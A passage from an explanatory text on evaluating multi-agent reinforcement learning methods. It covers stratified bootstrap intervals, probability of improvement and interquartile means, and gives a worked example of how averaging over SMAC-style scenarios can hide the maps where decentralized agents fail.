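A **stratified bootstrap interval** estimates how much a summary score would change if the researchers repeated their training runs. Suppose they have ten runs on each of 14 maps. For each map, a computer draws ten scores at random from that map's ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the 140 drawn scores. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means. The method is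 called "stratified" because every map contributes ten scores each time. Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

The **probability of improvement** estimates how often one method beats another. If method X scores 60, 70 and 80 on a map and method Y scores 50, 65 and 75, X wins six of the nine possible pairings, so the probability is 0.67. The overall figure is the average over maps. The measure ignores the size of each win, so a lead of one delivery counts as much as a lead of thirty.

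Agarwal and colleagues advise against tests that sort differences into "significant" and "not significant", because the lack of a significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. This applies to Argument A, which starts from a tie. On SMAC's corridor, for example, Papoudakis and colleagues found no significant difference between MAPPO, with a return of 17.1 ± 4.4, and the best method, with 18.6 ± 0.6. On those figures, MAPPO could be almost six points worse or about three points better. A tie is convincing only if the interval for the difference between the methods excludes any gap that matters.

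### Precise answers from unsuitable scenarios

The bootstrap resamples training runs but keeps the same scenarios, so its interval shows how the result might change with new seeds but not with other maps. QMIX's lead over VDN across 14 maps can have a narrow interval even if QMIX has no lead on six of them.

Extra runs also cannot add a property that a scenario lacks. Suppose a laboratory trains a central controller and a team of separate agents 1,000 times each on 3s5z and finds a difference of 0.1 ± 0.2 percentage points. This would be an excellent measurement of that map, but a script can win 3s5z, so controlling the agents separately could hardly be a disadvantage there. The result would not show how the two approaches compare in a warehouse where one robot knows which shelf another should fetch.

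Combining results from many scenarios can hide the ones in which agents need their teammates' observations. For example, a benchmark might have 14 scenarios with ten runs each. In 12 of them, agents don't need these observations, and both a central controller and separate agents score 0.9 in every run. In the other two, agents do need them, and the controller still scores 0.9 while the separate agents score 0.

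| Summary | Central control | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 100% | 86% |

Central control and separate agents have the same interquartile mean, because the calculation discards the lowest 35 of the separate agents' 140 scores, which include all 20 failed runs. Every bootstrap sample also gives a tie, so the interval has zero width. The probability that central control improves on separate agents, counting ties as half, is only 0.57.

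The last row of the table comes from a performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend. This curve shows the share of runs that score above each possible value. It shows that some runs failed but not in which scenarios, so a reader also needs the results for each scenario. Agarwal and colleagues caution that accounting for uncertainty is "not a panacea".

Researchers who want to study decentralization could therefore test the scenarios before comparing methods, first with an open-loop team and then with a team retrained on pooled observations. They could then give the scenarios that pass both tests their own summary and interval instead of averaging them with the rest.
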